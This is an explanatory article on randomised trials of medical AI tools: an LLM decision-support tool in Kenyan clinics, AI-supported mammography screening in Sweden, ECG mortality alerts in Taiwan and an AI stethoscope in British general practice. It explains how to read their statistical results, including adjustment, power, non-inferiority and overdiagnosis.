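The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. It covered returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, and safety events ranging from a missed diagnosis or inappropriate prescription to death. Two physicians from a panel of six reviewed each reported event without knowing the patient's group. Treatment failure is much closer to a final outcome than a rating of notes, although some of its components depend on judging the care.

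Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). The researchers compared the groups using odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. For rare events, a ratio of odds is almost the same as a ratio of risks. An odds ratio below 1 in this table means that the result was less common with the tool:

| Result | Adjusted odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
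|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 0.77 | 0.55 to 1.08 |
| Hospitalisation or death | 0.77 | 0.30 to 1.94 |
| Better rating for the diagnosis | 1.74 | 1.28 to 2.36 |
| Better rating for the treatment plan | 1.71 | 1.25 to 2.34 |
| Correct antibiotic use in patients with fever | 0.86 | 0.48 to 1.55 |
| New diagnosis of high blood pressure | 0.85 | 0.67 to 1.08 |

The better ratings come from the panel's review of notes from 2,000 visits, again without knowing which officers had the tool. Agweyu and colleagues treat these ratings as strong evidence that care improved as well as documentation. The results for specific conditions give little support for this, because the trial found no clear improvement in how officers used antibiotics or malaria drugs or managed high blood pressure or child malnutrition. Some of these comparisons involved few patients (315 for antibiotics), so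 they could have missed a real improvement.

The panel also reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts. It judged 92% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of these visits, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%, so they did not fully follow much of the advice that the panel approved of. The panel judged the officer's decision about whether to follow the advice unjustified in 72% of cases.

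Clinicians do not always tell good advice from bad. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 1,469 records from 2024, when clinicians had to press a button to consult the tool. It found potentially harmful advice in 115 records. Clinicians adopted that advice at least partly in 67 cases, although follow-up found that no patient came to harm as a result. In 118 cases, which may overlap with these, the tool led clinicians to remove a risk from their original notes. If the newer version had a similar mix of effects, the harmful advice would have cancelled part of the benefit.

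### Why the raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions

The raw failure rates give an odds ratio of 1.08, slightly unfavourable to the tool, whereas the adjusted ratio of 0.77 favours it. The adjusted figure comes from a model of this form:

log(odds of failure) = α + β × tool + clinic effect + officer effect

Here "tool" is 1 for patients whose officer had AI Consult and 0 for the rest, and the adjusted odds ratio is e^β. The other terms account for differences in failure rates between clinics and between officers that are unrelated to the tool. The adjusted odds ratio therefore comes mostly from comparing patients at the same clinic, while the raw rates pool patients from all clinics.

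Pooling can mislead if the two groups attend different clinics. In this invented example, the tool cuts failures by a quarter at both clinics:

| Clinic | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| North | 48 of 1,200 (4%) | 84 of 2,800 (3%) |
| South | 28 of 2,800 (1%) | 9 of 1,200 (0.75%) |
| Both | 76 of 4,000 (1.9%) | 93 of 4,000 (2.3%) |

The tool looks harmful overall because most patients in its group attended the clinic where failures are more common. If each group had half its patients at each clinic, the failure rates would be 2.5% without the tool and about 1.9% with it.

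Patients in the real trial were spread just as unevenly. The Kawangware clinic had 329 patients in the tool group and 24 in the control group, while Pipeline had 90 and 585. Eight of the 16 clinics accounted for 70% of the tool group but only 32% of the control group. Agweyu and colleagues say they adjusted for clinic and officer, but they do not explain why the result changed direction. They describe randomising officers in blocks of four, six or eight and mention no step to balance the groups within each clinic. Penda's earlier rollout did balance them, by giving the tool to half of the clinicians at each site.

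By a rough calculation, the mix of clinics could turn a true ratio of 0.77 into the raw result only if the failure rate without the tool were about 3.5% at those eight clinics and 1.3% at the others. A difference that large is possible, but the paper does not give failure rates by clinic. It does report that the estimated effect favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics. This fits the explanation, but it is weaker support than it seems because the method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

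Differences between officers could also contribute. Suppose one officer in the tool group saw several hundred patients and had an unusually high failure rate. Those patients would all count in the raw rate, but the model would attribute much of the excess to the officer.

The adjusted ratio is the better estimate because it compares patients in more similar circumstances. But it depends more on the statistical model being right, and a result that changes direction after adjustment deserves less confidence. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports "a 23% decrease in treatment failures" but omits that the tool group had eight more failures than the control group. The 23% is the statistical model's estimate of the reduction in the odds of failure.

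### How many patients a trial would need

The trial was too small to detect a moderate benefit reliably, because treatment failure was rare. If researchers could randomise patients individually, the number they would need in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] ÷ (p₀ − p₁)²

Here p₀ is the failure rate without the tool and p₁ is the rate with it. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a true difference. For a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.0344 ÷ 0.000025, or about 10,800 patients per group.

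To allow for clustering by officer, the researchers planned for 1.5 times as many patients as the formula gives:

| Fall in treatment failure | Patients per group before clustering | Patients per group after clustering |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0% to 1.0% | 2,300 | 3,500 |
| 2.0% to 1.5% | 10,800 | 16,200 |
| 2.0% to 1.75% | 46,200 | 69,300 |

Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, and about 4,700 patients per group were enough for that. But if the tool had cut failures from 2.0% to 1.5%, the trial would have had only about a one in three chance of finding a significant difference.

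The earlier study gave little reason to expect failures to halve. If every treatment failure resulted from a treatment error, and the tool prevented 13% of errors regardless of how serious they were, failures would fall by 13%, from 2.0% to about 1.75%. Detecting that would take about 139,000 patients in total. Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the trial, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take the same number, but the article does not include his assumptions.

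The true effect could be smaller than this, since some patients get worse even with perfect care. It could also be larger if the tool is best at preventing the most dangerous errors. Korom and colleagues found that treatment errors fell by 18% in visits with a red alert about treatment, compared with 13% across all visits.

Hospitalisation and death matter more to patients than most treatment failures do, but they are even rarer. Only 31 of the trial's patients died or were hospitalised. The researchers considered enlarging the trial to study these events but decided against it when simulations showed that they would need more than 100,000 patients.

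### No effect shown is not the same as no effect

The P value for treatment failure was 0.13, so if the tool made no difference, about 13% of such trials would produce an adjusted result at least this far from no difference. The result could plausibly be due to chance or to a real benefit.

The range of effects compatible with the data is more informative than the P value. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the tool leads to five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a 95% range from 13 fewer to 1 more. If the estimate applied to all of the roughly 400,000 visits Penda handles each year, the tool would prevent about 2,000 failures a year, with a 95% range from 5,200 prevented to 400 added.

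According to the paper's summary, the tool "did not reduce treatment failure" and any benefit is probably modest. The data do not rule out a reduction. Calling any benefit modest is reasonable in absolute terms, but preventing 13 failures per 1,000 would eliminate more than half of the failures.

The range also depends on the adjustment. Without it, there were 1.5 more failures per 1,000 patients with the tool, with a range from about 4 fewer to 7 more even before allowing for clustering. Anyone who doubts the adjustment therefore has less reason to be confident that the tool does no harm.

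The evidence on serious harm is weaker still. Fourteen patients in the tool group and 17 in the control group died or went to hospital, and reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool. But the confidence interval includes a near doubling of the odds of death or hospitalization. Agweyu and colleagues call the tool safe in their summary but later acknowledge that the trial was too small to detect rare harms.

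A clinic might still reasonably keep the tool. Running the model cost 4 cents per patient, so if it does prevent five treatment failures per 1,000 patients, preventing each one costs about $8. In an analysis the researchers added after the trial, antibiotic spending was 15 cents per patient lower with the tool. That more than covers the cost of running the model, but not necessarily the cost of software and training.

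### What could have hidden a benefit

Officers in the control group may have learned from the tool. They worked in the same clinics as officers who had it, and a software fault briefly gave some of them access. In the earlier study, one clinician said better notes had "a ripple effect on non users of AI".

Many control officers had also probably used AI Consult. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, report that use of the older version grew from 4% to 47% of visits during 2024. Half of the clinicians in the 2025 error study then had the newer version until four days before the trial. Over those 11 weeks, the share of their visits in which the first check produced a red alert fell from 45% to 35%, which suggests they had learned to avoid some mistakes without help. If those habits lasted, the trial measured the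 effect of continued access among staff who had already learned from the tool. Introducing it to clinicians who had never used it could have a larger effect.

Korom and colleagues found a clear reduction in treatment errors only after Penda's coaching began. Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives to use the tool, because they wanted to study it under routine conditions. A trial with similar coaching might have found a larger effect on patients.

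The exclusions could have shifted the result in either direction. The researchers left out 306 patients who saw officers from both groups and 254 who saw more than one officer from the same group. They describe their main analysis as intention-to-treat and say it kept patients whose care departed from the protocol, but the reported results exclude these 560. Some of them saw a second officer for a follow-up review, so they may have been sicker than average. The researchers also lost contact with 61 patients in the tool group and 29 in the control group. Both the exclusions and the losses were small shares of the total, but the raw difference between the groups was only eight failures.

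Two weeks is also too short to capture some of the benefits. Michigan Public describes a four-month-old boy who came to a Penda clinic with what seemed to be a cold. AI Consult flagged his fast heart rate, the clinical officer listened to his heart, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. If the officer had missed it, the consequences might not have appeared within 14 days. High blood pressure and diabetes also do most of their damage over years.

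Penda's care was already unusually good, which left less room for improvement. According to Korom and colleagues, earlier automatic reminders and other quality improvements had raised adherence to guidelines from 40%, the national level, to over 90%. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the tool might help more in clinics with lower standards. The Nigerian study is a reason for caution, because health workers there wrote original plans with serious shortcomings but were only slightly more likely than chance to follow the advice that would have brought those plans closer to the physician's.

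## Swedish breast screening: a trial that randomised 105,934 women

Researchers in the Swedish trial, MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), were able to randomise individual women. The Kenyan researchers had randomised clinicians instead, because a clinician who learned from the tool might treat every patient differently. The Swedish researchers followed the women for two years to count the cancers that screening had not caught. They compared AI-supported screening with the normal practice in European screening programmes, in which two radiologists read each mammogram (an X-ray image of the breast). In the AI group, one radiologist read most mammograms, and a score from AI software determined which ones went to a second.

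### The two reading procedures

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe the trial in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. Software called Transpara gave each mammogram in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10:

| Risk score | Radiologists | Help and instructions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | One | The score |
| 8 or 9 | One | The score and marks on suspicious areas |
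| 10 | Two | The score and marks on suspicious areas |
| 10, among the top 1% of risks | Two | The same, plus an instruction to recall the woman for tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm |

The software's settings should have put about a tenth of mammograms at each score, but only 7.2% scored 10. Radiologists saw the score from the start and switched on the marks only after reading the images themselves. They made the final decision and recalled only 38.9% of the women in the top band. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. Radiologists in either group could refer difficult cases to a consensus meeting.

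The image archive randomly assigned each woman to a group after a radiographer had taken her mammogram. Neither the woman nor the radiographer knew which group she was in, and only 172 women opted out. Individual randomisation suits this setting because software can apply the AI to one image and not the next, and one woman's reading has little effect on another's. It also needs a much smaller sample than cluster randomisation.

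The same 16 radiologists read mammograms from both groups. Before each session they rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms to read. This kept differences in skill between radiologists from favouring either group. The software failed on 342 mammograms, which then had the standard reading, but the researchers still counted those women in the AI group.

The trial therefore estimates the effect of replacing one whole procedure with another. It does not show how much of the effect comes from the marks, knowing the score, the instruction to recall, or having one reader instead of two. In studies in Sweden and Hungary that used AI in other ways, screening with AI found only 4–5% more cancers than double reading. Hernström and colleagues suggest that differences in the software and its role may explain why MASAI found a larger increase.

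An AI score can also lead to a different action. In the ScreenTrustMRI trial, which Hall (2026) reports in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI in Breast Cancer Screening?*, researchers used the score to select women with normal mammograms for an extra MRI scan. Women who had the scan had less than a fifth of the rate of "early detection failure". Because the MRI scan found the cancers, we can learn little from this result about using AI to read mammograms.

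One advantage of testing the whole procedure is that MASAI's results include any harm from the software's mistakes. Sánchez reviews an experiment in which 10 British screening readers looked at 60 examinations with and without AI. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without it and 39% with it. The experiment was small and deliberately included many AI errors, so such losses should be much rarer in ordinary screening.

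### Less reading and more cancers found

The first results came in 2023 and covered 80,033 women. According to Sánchez, radiologists did 44.3% fewer readings in the AI group and found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 in the control group. The difference in detection fell just short of statistical significance, so the researchers concluded only that detection had not declined.

Hernström and colleagues published results for all the women in February 2025:

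| Result | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |

Radiologists again did 44% fewer readings with AI. They detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, an increase of 29% (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%). With AI, they found 76 more cancers and raised seven more false alarms. Their hours would fall by less than 44% if each reading takes longer when there are scores and marks to check.

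### Interval cancers and non-inferiority

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect but doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. In January 2026, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* that there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it.

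MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new procedure is worse than the old one by more than a set margin. This makes sense when the new procedure has some other advantage, in this case less work for radiologists. The researchers set the margin at 20%. If R is the interval cancer rate with AI divided by the rate with double reading, the hypotheses are:

Null hypothesis: R ≥ 1.20

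Alternative: R < 1.20

The researchers could reject the null hypothesis if the whole 95% confidence interval for R lay below 1.20. R was 0.88, with an interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the AI procedure passed narrowly. It would have failed with a margin of 15% instead of 20%. The 20% margin allows about 19 extra interval cancers among the 53,000 women in the AI group. Whether nearly halving the readings would justify that many extra cancers is a value judgement.

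Showing that AI reduces interval cancers is harder, because the whole confidence interval would have to lie below 1. It extends above 1, so the data are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. With a P value of 0.41, chance could easily explain the difference. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the difference as 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, with a range of 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more.

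Gommers and colleagues acknowledge that the trial "was not powered to show superiority" (quoted in Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*). By the sample-size formula used for the Kenyan trial, a trial would need about 570,000 women per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 12% reduction.

Better reading can prevent only some interval cancers, because others are invisible at screening or have not yet developed. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* reports that radiologists reviewed 46 interval cancers and judged that 41% had shown no sign on the earlier images. According to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), radiologists could have spotted 20–30% of interval cancers earlier. Even if the AI procedure had prevented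 a quarter of interval cancers, MASAI would have had less than a 50% chance of finding a significant reduction.

The ecancer article nevertheless presents the 12% reduction as an established effect. It also quotes Kristina Lång, who led the trial, as saying that earlier detection led to fewer aggressive or advanced cancers between screenings. The counts do favour AI, but calculating rough confidence intervals from them shows that chance could explain each difference:

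| Interval cancers | AI group | Control group | Ratio of rates | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 82 | 93 | 0.88 | 0.65 to 1.18 |
| Invasive | 75 | 89 | 0.84 | 0.62 to 1.14 |
| Larger than 20 mm or more advanced | 38 | 48 | 0.79 | 0.52 to 1.21 |
| Aggressive subtypes | 43 | 59 | 0.73 | 0.49 to 1.08 |

Invasive cancers have spread into surrounding breast tissue. The aggressive subtypes are every invasive subtype except luminal A, which has the best outlook. These groups overlap, so the four favourable results are not independent of one another.

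### Why finding more cancers can be good or bad

Finding a cancer early can make treatment easier and more successful. But some cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause symptoms. Finding one of these is called overdiagnosis, and it can lead to surgery or radiotherapy that cannot help the woman. Researchers disagree about how common overdiagnosis is. AuntMinnie's *U.K. panel seeks to end confusion on breast screening* reports a British panel's estimate that 19% of breast cancers diagnosed in women invited to screening were overdiagnosed.

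The outcomes of a screening trial form a ladder. Those on the higher rungs matter more to women but take longer to measure:

| Outcome | MASAI's result | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 29% more | Counts overdiagnosis as success |
| Interval cancers | 12% fewer, possibly by chance | Preventing one may not prevent a death |
| Advanced cancers in later years | Follow-up planned | Needs further screening rounds |
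| Deaths from breast cancer | Not an endpoint | Needs many years and a far larger trial |

Interval cancers are a better surrogate outcome than detection because overdiagnosis barely reduces their number. A cancer that would never have caused symptoms would rarely have become an interval cancer if screening had missed it.

Sensitivity, the share of all cancers that radiologists found at screening, lacks this advantage. It was 80.5% with AI (338 of 420 cancers) and 73.8% without (262 of 355), a statistically significant difference. But if all 76 extra cancers found with AI had been harmless and AI had prevented no interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen to 78% (338 of 431). Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom radiologists correctly did not recall, was 98.5% in both groups.

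Randomisation should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed 65 more in the AI group over the whole period. Radiologists found 76 more at screening, but only 11 fewer were diagnosed afterwards. Chance alone would rarely produce an excess this large, so most of the 65 must be either cancers that would have been diagnosed later or cases of overdiagnosis.

Combining the 2025 and 2026 results shows which cancers make up the excess:

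| Cancers | At screening, AI | Interval, AI | Total, AI | At screening, control | Interval, control | Total, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive subtypes | 98 | 43 | 141 | 77 | 59 | 136 |
| All others | 240 | 39 | 279 | 185 | 34 | 219 |
| All | 338 | 82 | 420 | 262 | 93 | 355 |

For aggressive subtypes, the totals are nearly equal. Radiologists found 21 more at screening and 16 fewer appeared between screenings. Earlier detection would produce this pattern, although chance could explain either difference. Almost all of the excess is among the other cancers, mostly luminal A cancers and in situ cancers (those that have not spread into surrounding tissue). These are the most likely to be overdiagnosed. They also tend to grow slowly, so many of those that would eventually have caused symptoms would have taken more than two years to do so.

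Stephen Duffy, a professor of cancer screening, raised this concern about the 2023 results in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to interim safety analysis of randomised trial on AI-supported mammography screening*. He noted the increase in in situ cancers and said that fears of overdiagnosis would lessen if cancer grades and subtypes were similar in the two groups.

Those figures, which Hernström and colleagues published in 2025, are partly reassuring. Each group had three low-grade in situ cancers of the ducts, so the AI group's extra ones were all intermediate or high grade. Luminal A cancers made up 61% of invasive cancers with AI and 63% without. But 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were grade I, the least aggressive grade, which made up 37% of invasive cancers with AI and 31% without.

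*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, interprets the extra detection as a benefit because most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. This is limited evidence, since an overdiagnosed invasive cancer would usually look the same. A fall in advanced cancers would be more convincing. Counting cancers found both at screening and afterwards, 82 were larger than 20 mm or more advanced with AI, compared with 96 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

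Longer follow-up should help distinguish overdiagnosis from early diagnosis. Queen Mary University of London describes a study in which nearly 1% of screened women would have seemed overdiagnosed if researchers had stopped following them at age 70. After seven more years, three-quarters of those excess cancers turned out to have been diagnosed early.

### Deaths and other settings

Nobody knows whether reading mammograms with AI prevents deaths. *It's not time to abandon routine screening mammography* (MDedge, 2020), a commentary on a British screening trial, notes that deaths from breast cancer typically occur 7 to 10 years after diagnosis. It also estimates that routine screening of women in their 40s prevents about one death per 1,000 women. If AI increased that benefit by a tenth, it would prevent about five deaths among the 53,000 women in MASAI's AI group, too few for the trial to detect.

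In *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study* (Hall, 2026), the American radiologists Wendie Berg and Stamatia Destounis point out that the trial covered only one round of screening, so the benefits might not last. A third, Amy Patel, doubts that the results apply to the United States, where one radiologist normally reads each mammogram. A US hospital would be adding AI to that single reading, but MASAI had no comparison group in which one radiologist read each mammogram without AI.

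The researchers accept much of this criticism and acknowledge that they tested one AI system with one make of mammography machine in one country, and that their radiologists were moderately to highly experienced. Lång told AuntMinnie (*AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*) that the team plans to study the next screening round, advanced cancers and costs. The team is also running the software on the control group's mammograms. Comparing women with similar scores in the two groups should help show how AI changes radiologists' decisions.

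Studies outside Sweden have also measured detection. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings when Denmark introduced AI. In a German study of 463,094 women, the rate was 6.7 with AI and 5.7 without. Neither study randomised women, and both results concern detection, the lowest rung of the ladder. England announced a larger trial in November 2026. It will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

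In *Why All Mammograms Should Incorporate A.I.*, Topol argues that screening programmes should adopt AI now. In MASAI, AI-supported screening needed fewer readings and had a non-inferior interval cancer rate, which is enough to justify adopting it in a programme that resembles Sweden's and is short of radiologists. A programme that expects AI to reduce advanced cancers or deaths would be relying on effects the trial has not established.

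### What happens to radiologists' own skill

Using AI may change how well radiologists read without it. The main evidence for such an effect comes from the Polish colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in which doctors found adenomas less often in unassisted examinations after AI became routine. According to Sánchez, the researchers retrospectively compared 795 unassisted examinations from the three months before the centres introduced AI with 648 from the three months after, performed by 19 experienced doctors at four centres.

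The share of examinations that found an adenoma fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so chance is an unlikely explanation. After adjustment for other measured differences, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. But the study was observational. If doctors tended to use AI for patients more likely to have adenomas, for example, the detection rate in the remaining examinations would fall even if no doctor had lost skill.

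MASAI could not detect a similar loss, because the same radiologists read for both groups. If working with AI made them worse at reading without it, they would find fewer cancers in the control group, and the trial would overestimate the benefit of AI. For example, if they would have found 5.5 cancers per 1,000 women in the control group had they never used AI, rather than the 5.0 they did find, introducing AI would have added 0.9 cancers per 1,000, not the 1.4 that the trial measured. If they instead learned from the AI's marks and improved at reading without it, the trial would underestimate the benefit.

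Comparing the 2023 and 2025 results gives a rough idea of how detection changed during the trial. With AI, detection rose from 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women among the earlier participants to about 7.2 among the last 26,000 or so. Without AI, it fell from 5.1 to about 4.5. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the larger benefit in the full results may reflect radiologists' growing experience with AI and trust in it. The drop in the control group is consistent with radiologists losing skill, but both changes are small enough to be due to chance.

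To measure how AI affects radiologists' skill, researchers could randomise screening centres to work with or without it, and regularly test radiologists at every centre on reading mammograms unaided. A loss of skill would matter most when the software is unavailable or fails to process a mammogram, as happened with 342 mammograms in MASAI.

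## Heart disease: an electrocardiogram alert and an AI stethoscope

The Swedish screening trial was too small to show whether AI prevents deaths. A Taiwanese trial with less than a sixth as many people found fewer deaths with AI. It could detect the difference partly because its patients were in hospital and far more likely to die. The software it tested reads electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, and warns physicians about patients at high risk of dying. A British trial gave an AI stethoscope, another tool for finding hidden heart disease, to 96 general practices and compared them with 109 others. The practices with the stethoscope diagnosed no more heart failure than the others, and by the end of the year most of them had stopped using it or rarely used it.

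### The electrocardiogram alert

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) report the Taiwanese trial in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*. The trial involved 39 physicians and 15,965 of their patients at two hospitals, and its main outcome was death from any cause within 90 days. Topol writes in *When Medical AI Is Lifesaving* that none of the 88 randomised trials of medical AI published before this one had aimed primarily to reduce deaths.

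The researchers randomised individual patients. For patients in the alert group, the physician received an AI report on the ECG, plus a warning message if the predicted risk was higher than that of 95% of people in an earlier reference population. About 10% of the hospital patients crossed this threshold because they were sicker than the reference population.

Within 90 days, 3.6% of the alert group and 4.3% of the control group had died, or about seven fewer deaths per 1,000 patients with the alerts. The hazard ratio, which compares the two groups' death rates over time, was 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99), so the data are compatible with anything from a 30% reduction in the death rate to almost no reduction. Physicians knew which patients had alerts, but that could hardly bias a count of deaths. Many of the researchers could profit if hospitals outside Taiwan's military system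 adopt the algorithm.

Among patients with high-risk ECGs, the hazard ratio was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.90). This result is more credible than most subgroup findings, which can arise by chance when researchers examine many subgroups. Lin and colleagues planned the analysis in advance, and only high-risk patients triggered warnings, so this group should benefit if the warnings worked. The software scored ECGs in both groups, which allowed a fair comparison between high-risk patients whose physicians received a warning and those whose physicians did not.

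A rough calculation shows how much these patients mattered to the overall result. If the alerts made no difference to anyone else, then

overall ratio = 1 + q × (ratio among high-risk patients − 1)

where q is the share of all deaths that would have occurred among high-risk patients without the alerts. With ratios of 0.83 and 0.69, q is about 0.55. The software had picked out a tenth of the patients, and they accounted for roughly half of the deaths.

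### How the alerts might have prevented deaths

High-risk patients in the alert group received more intensive care than those in the control group, and fewer of them died of heart disease (0.2% compared with 2.4%). The warnings may have led physicians to move patients to intensive care in time to treat a failing heart. But if the two trial groups were equal in size, each had about 800 high-risk patients, and those percentages represent only about 2 and 19 deaths. With so few deaths, the hazard ratio of 0.07 has a wide confidence interval, from 0.01 to 0.56. Seventeen fewer cardiac deaths would also explain less than a third of the overall difference of about 56 deaths.

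The remaining difference is easier to explain if the software detects serious illness in general. In the control group, patients with high scores were also more likely to die of cancer and sepsis. Intensive care, an earlier examination or an extra test could have helped some of these patients too. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know exactly how the alerts reduced deaths. Finding out would take a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect comes from a particular change in care. Ong, Ang and colleagues (2026) found no such analysis in the 31 trials they reviewed in *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care*.

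The same physicians could have patients in both groups, so the intervention may have affected care in the control group and made the benefit look smaller than it was. Competition between the groups for intensive care beds may have made it look larger.

*Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* describes another Taiwanese trial, in which similar software screened for a low ejection fraction, a sign that the heart is pumping weakly. According to Ong and colleagues, the trial had 13,631 patients, and the rate of new diagnoses was 50% higher with AI. Deaths within 30 days did not fall (hazard ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.84 to 1.17). Treating a weak heart may take longer than a month to save lives, whereas the other software was meant to find patients in danger of dying soon. The two results do not clearly conflict,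 however, because the interval includes a reduction of up to 16%.

### The AI stethoscope

Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026) report the British trial in *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*. They randomly assigned 96 practices, with 701,933 registered patients, to receive AI stethoscopes and training. Another 109 practices, with 851,242 patients, continued as usual.

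The device works as an ordinary stethoscope but can also record 15 seconds of heart sounds and electrical activity. Three algorithms then report whether the patient seems to have a low ejection fraction, valve disease or atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke). *Artificial intelligence in early heart failure detection* cites an encouraging American study of 2,960 adults, in which an AI stethoscope detected low ejection fraction with an AUC of 0.85.

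The main outcome was the rate of new heart failure diagnoses in patients' records over 12 months. The rate in practices with the stethoscope was 0.94 times the rate in the others (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02). Hinze's *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined* also reports no significant increase in diagnoses of atrial fibrillation or valve disease. The share of heart failure diagnoses made in hospital did not change significantly either, although the researchers had hoped that GPs would find the condition before it put patients in hospital.

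Unlike the Kenyan trial, this one was precise enough to rule out a worthwhile benefit on its main outcome. The biostatistician Thomas Lumley points out in StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026) that the interval's upper limit is a 2% increase. The trial was designed to detect a 22% increase, according to its protocol (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2025).

Medcalf, in *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, gives 1,342 new cases of heart failure with the stethoscope and 1,984 without it, or 1.9 and 2.3 per 1,000 registered patients. The ratio of these rates is 0.82, which looks worse for the stethoscope than the reported ratio of 0.94. The two ratios presumably differ because the researchers' statistical model allowed for differences between practices.

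### How much practices used it

Clinicians recorded 12,725 examinations with the AI stethoscope, covering at most 1.8% of the patients registered with their practices. Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet* (2026) reports that after 12 months, 70% of practices had stopped using the device or used it infrequently. Pillay reports in *The Algorithm Is Not Enough!* that nearly 40% had stopped altogether. Five practices made 34% of all the recordings, and one of them made nearly a fifth.

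Clinicians found it hard to get a clean recording and had to type the results into patients' records themselves. They ranked a connection to the record system above financial incentives as a way to increase use.

Use was nevertheless higher than the researchers had planned for. They had expected each practice to examine at least 60 patients a year, less than 1% of the average British practice's list of 8,500, but practices averaged about 133 examinations. The protocol also allowed for more training, or for connecting the device to the record system, if average use fell below five recordings per practice per month. The average over the whole year was about 11. This threshold is a poor warning sign because a few enthusiastic practices can keep the average above it while others stop using the device.

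### What happens if a health service supplies the tool

The researchers' main analysis was by intention to treat, so it compared everyone registered with the practices that received stethoscopes with everyone registered with the control practices. A health service considering the device needs to know the effect of supplying it, training clinicians and letting them decide when to use it. That estimate has to include the practices that stopped using the stethoscopes, because an unused device can't help detect heart failure.

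The result says little about what the device does for a patient whom a clinician examines with it. In an invented example, practices have 100,000 patients, of whom they would diagnose 200 with heart failure in a year without the tool. Wherever clinicians use the tool, it doubles the number of diagnoses:

| Patients examined | Diagnoses among them without the tool | Diagnoses among them with the tool | Diagnoses among all patients | Overall increase |
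|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 10 | 205 | 2.5% |
| 1,000, chosen for high risk | 40 | 80 | 240 | 20% |
| 20,000 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 50% |

When clinicians examine 1% of patients, the tool works as well as in the other rows but increases diagnoses only from 200 to 205. The British trial could not have detected such a small increase because its confidence interval extended about eight percentage points either side of the estimate.

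Examining more people or choosing them better can increase the overall effect. The formula for the Taiwanese trial applies here too, with q as the share of diagnoses that would have occurred among examined patients anyway. q is 2.5% in the first row and 20% in the second, although clinicians examine the same number of people in both. In Taiwan the software selected the patients, so warnings about a tenth of them could noticeably reduce deaths among all patients.

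### Comparing examined patients with others

Kelshiker and colleagues also carried out a per-protocol analysis, which compares people according to the care they received. They matched patients examined with the AI stethoscope to similar patients at control practices who had seen a clinician in person at least once. The examined patients were much more likely to receive a diagnosis:

| Condition | Ratio of diagnosis rates | 95% confidence interval |
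|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 2.33 | 1.28 to 4.26 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 3.45 | 2.24 to 5.32 |
| Valve disease | 1.92 | 1.09 to 3.40 |

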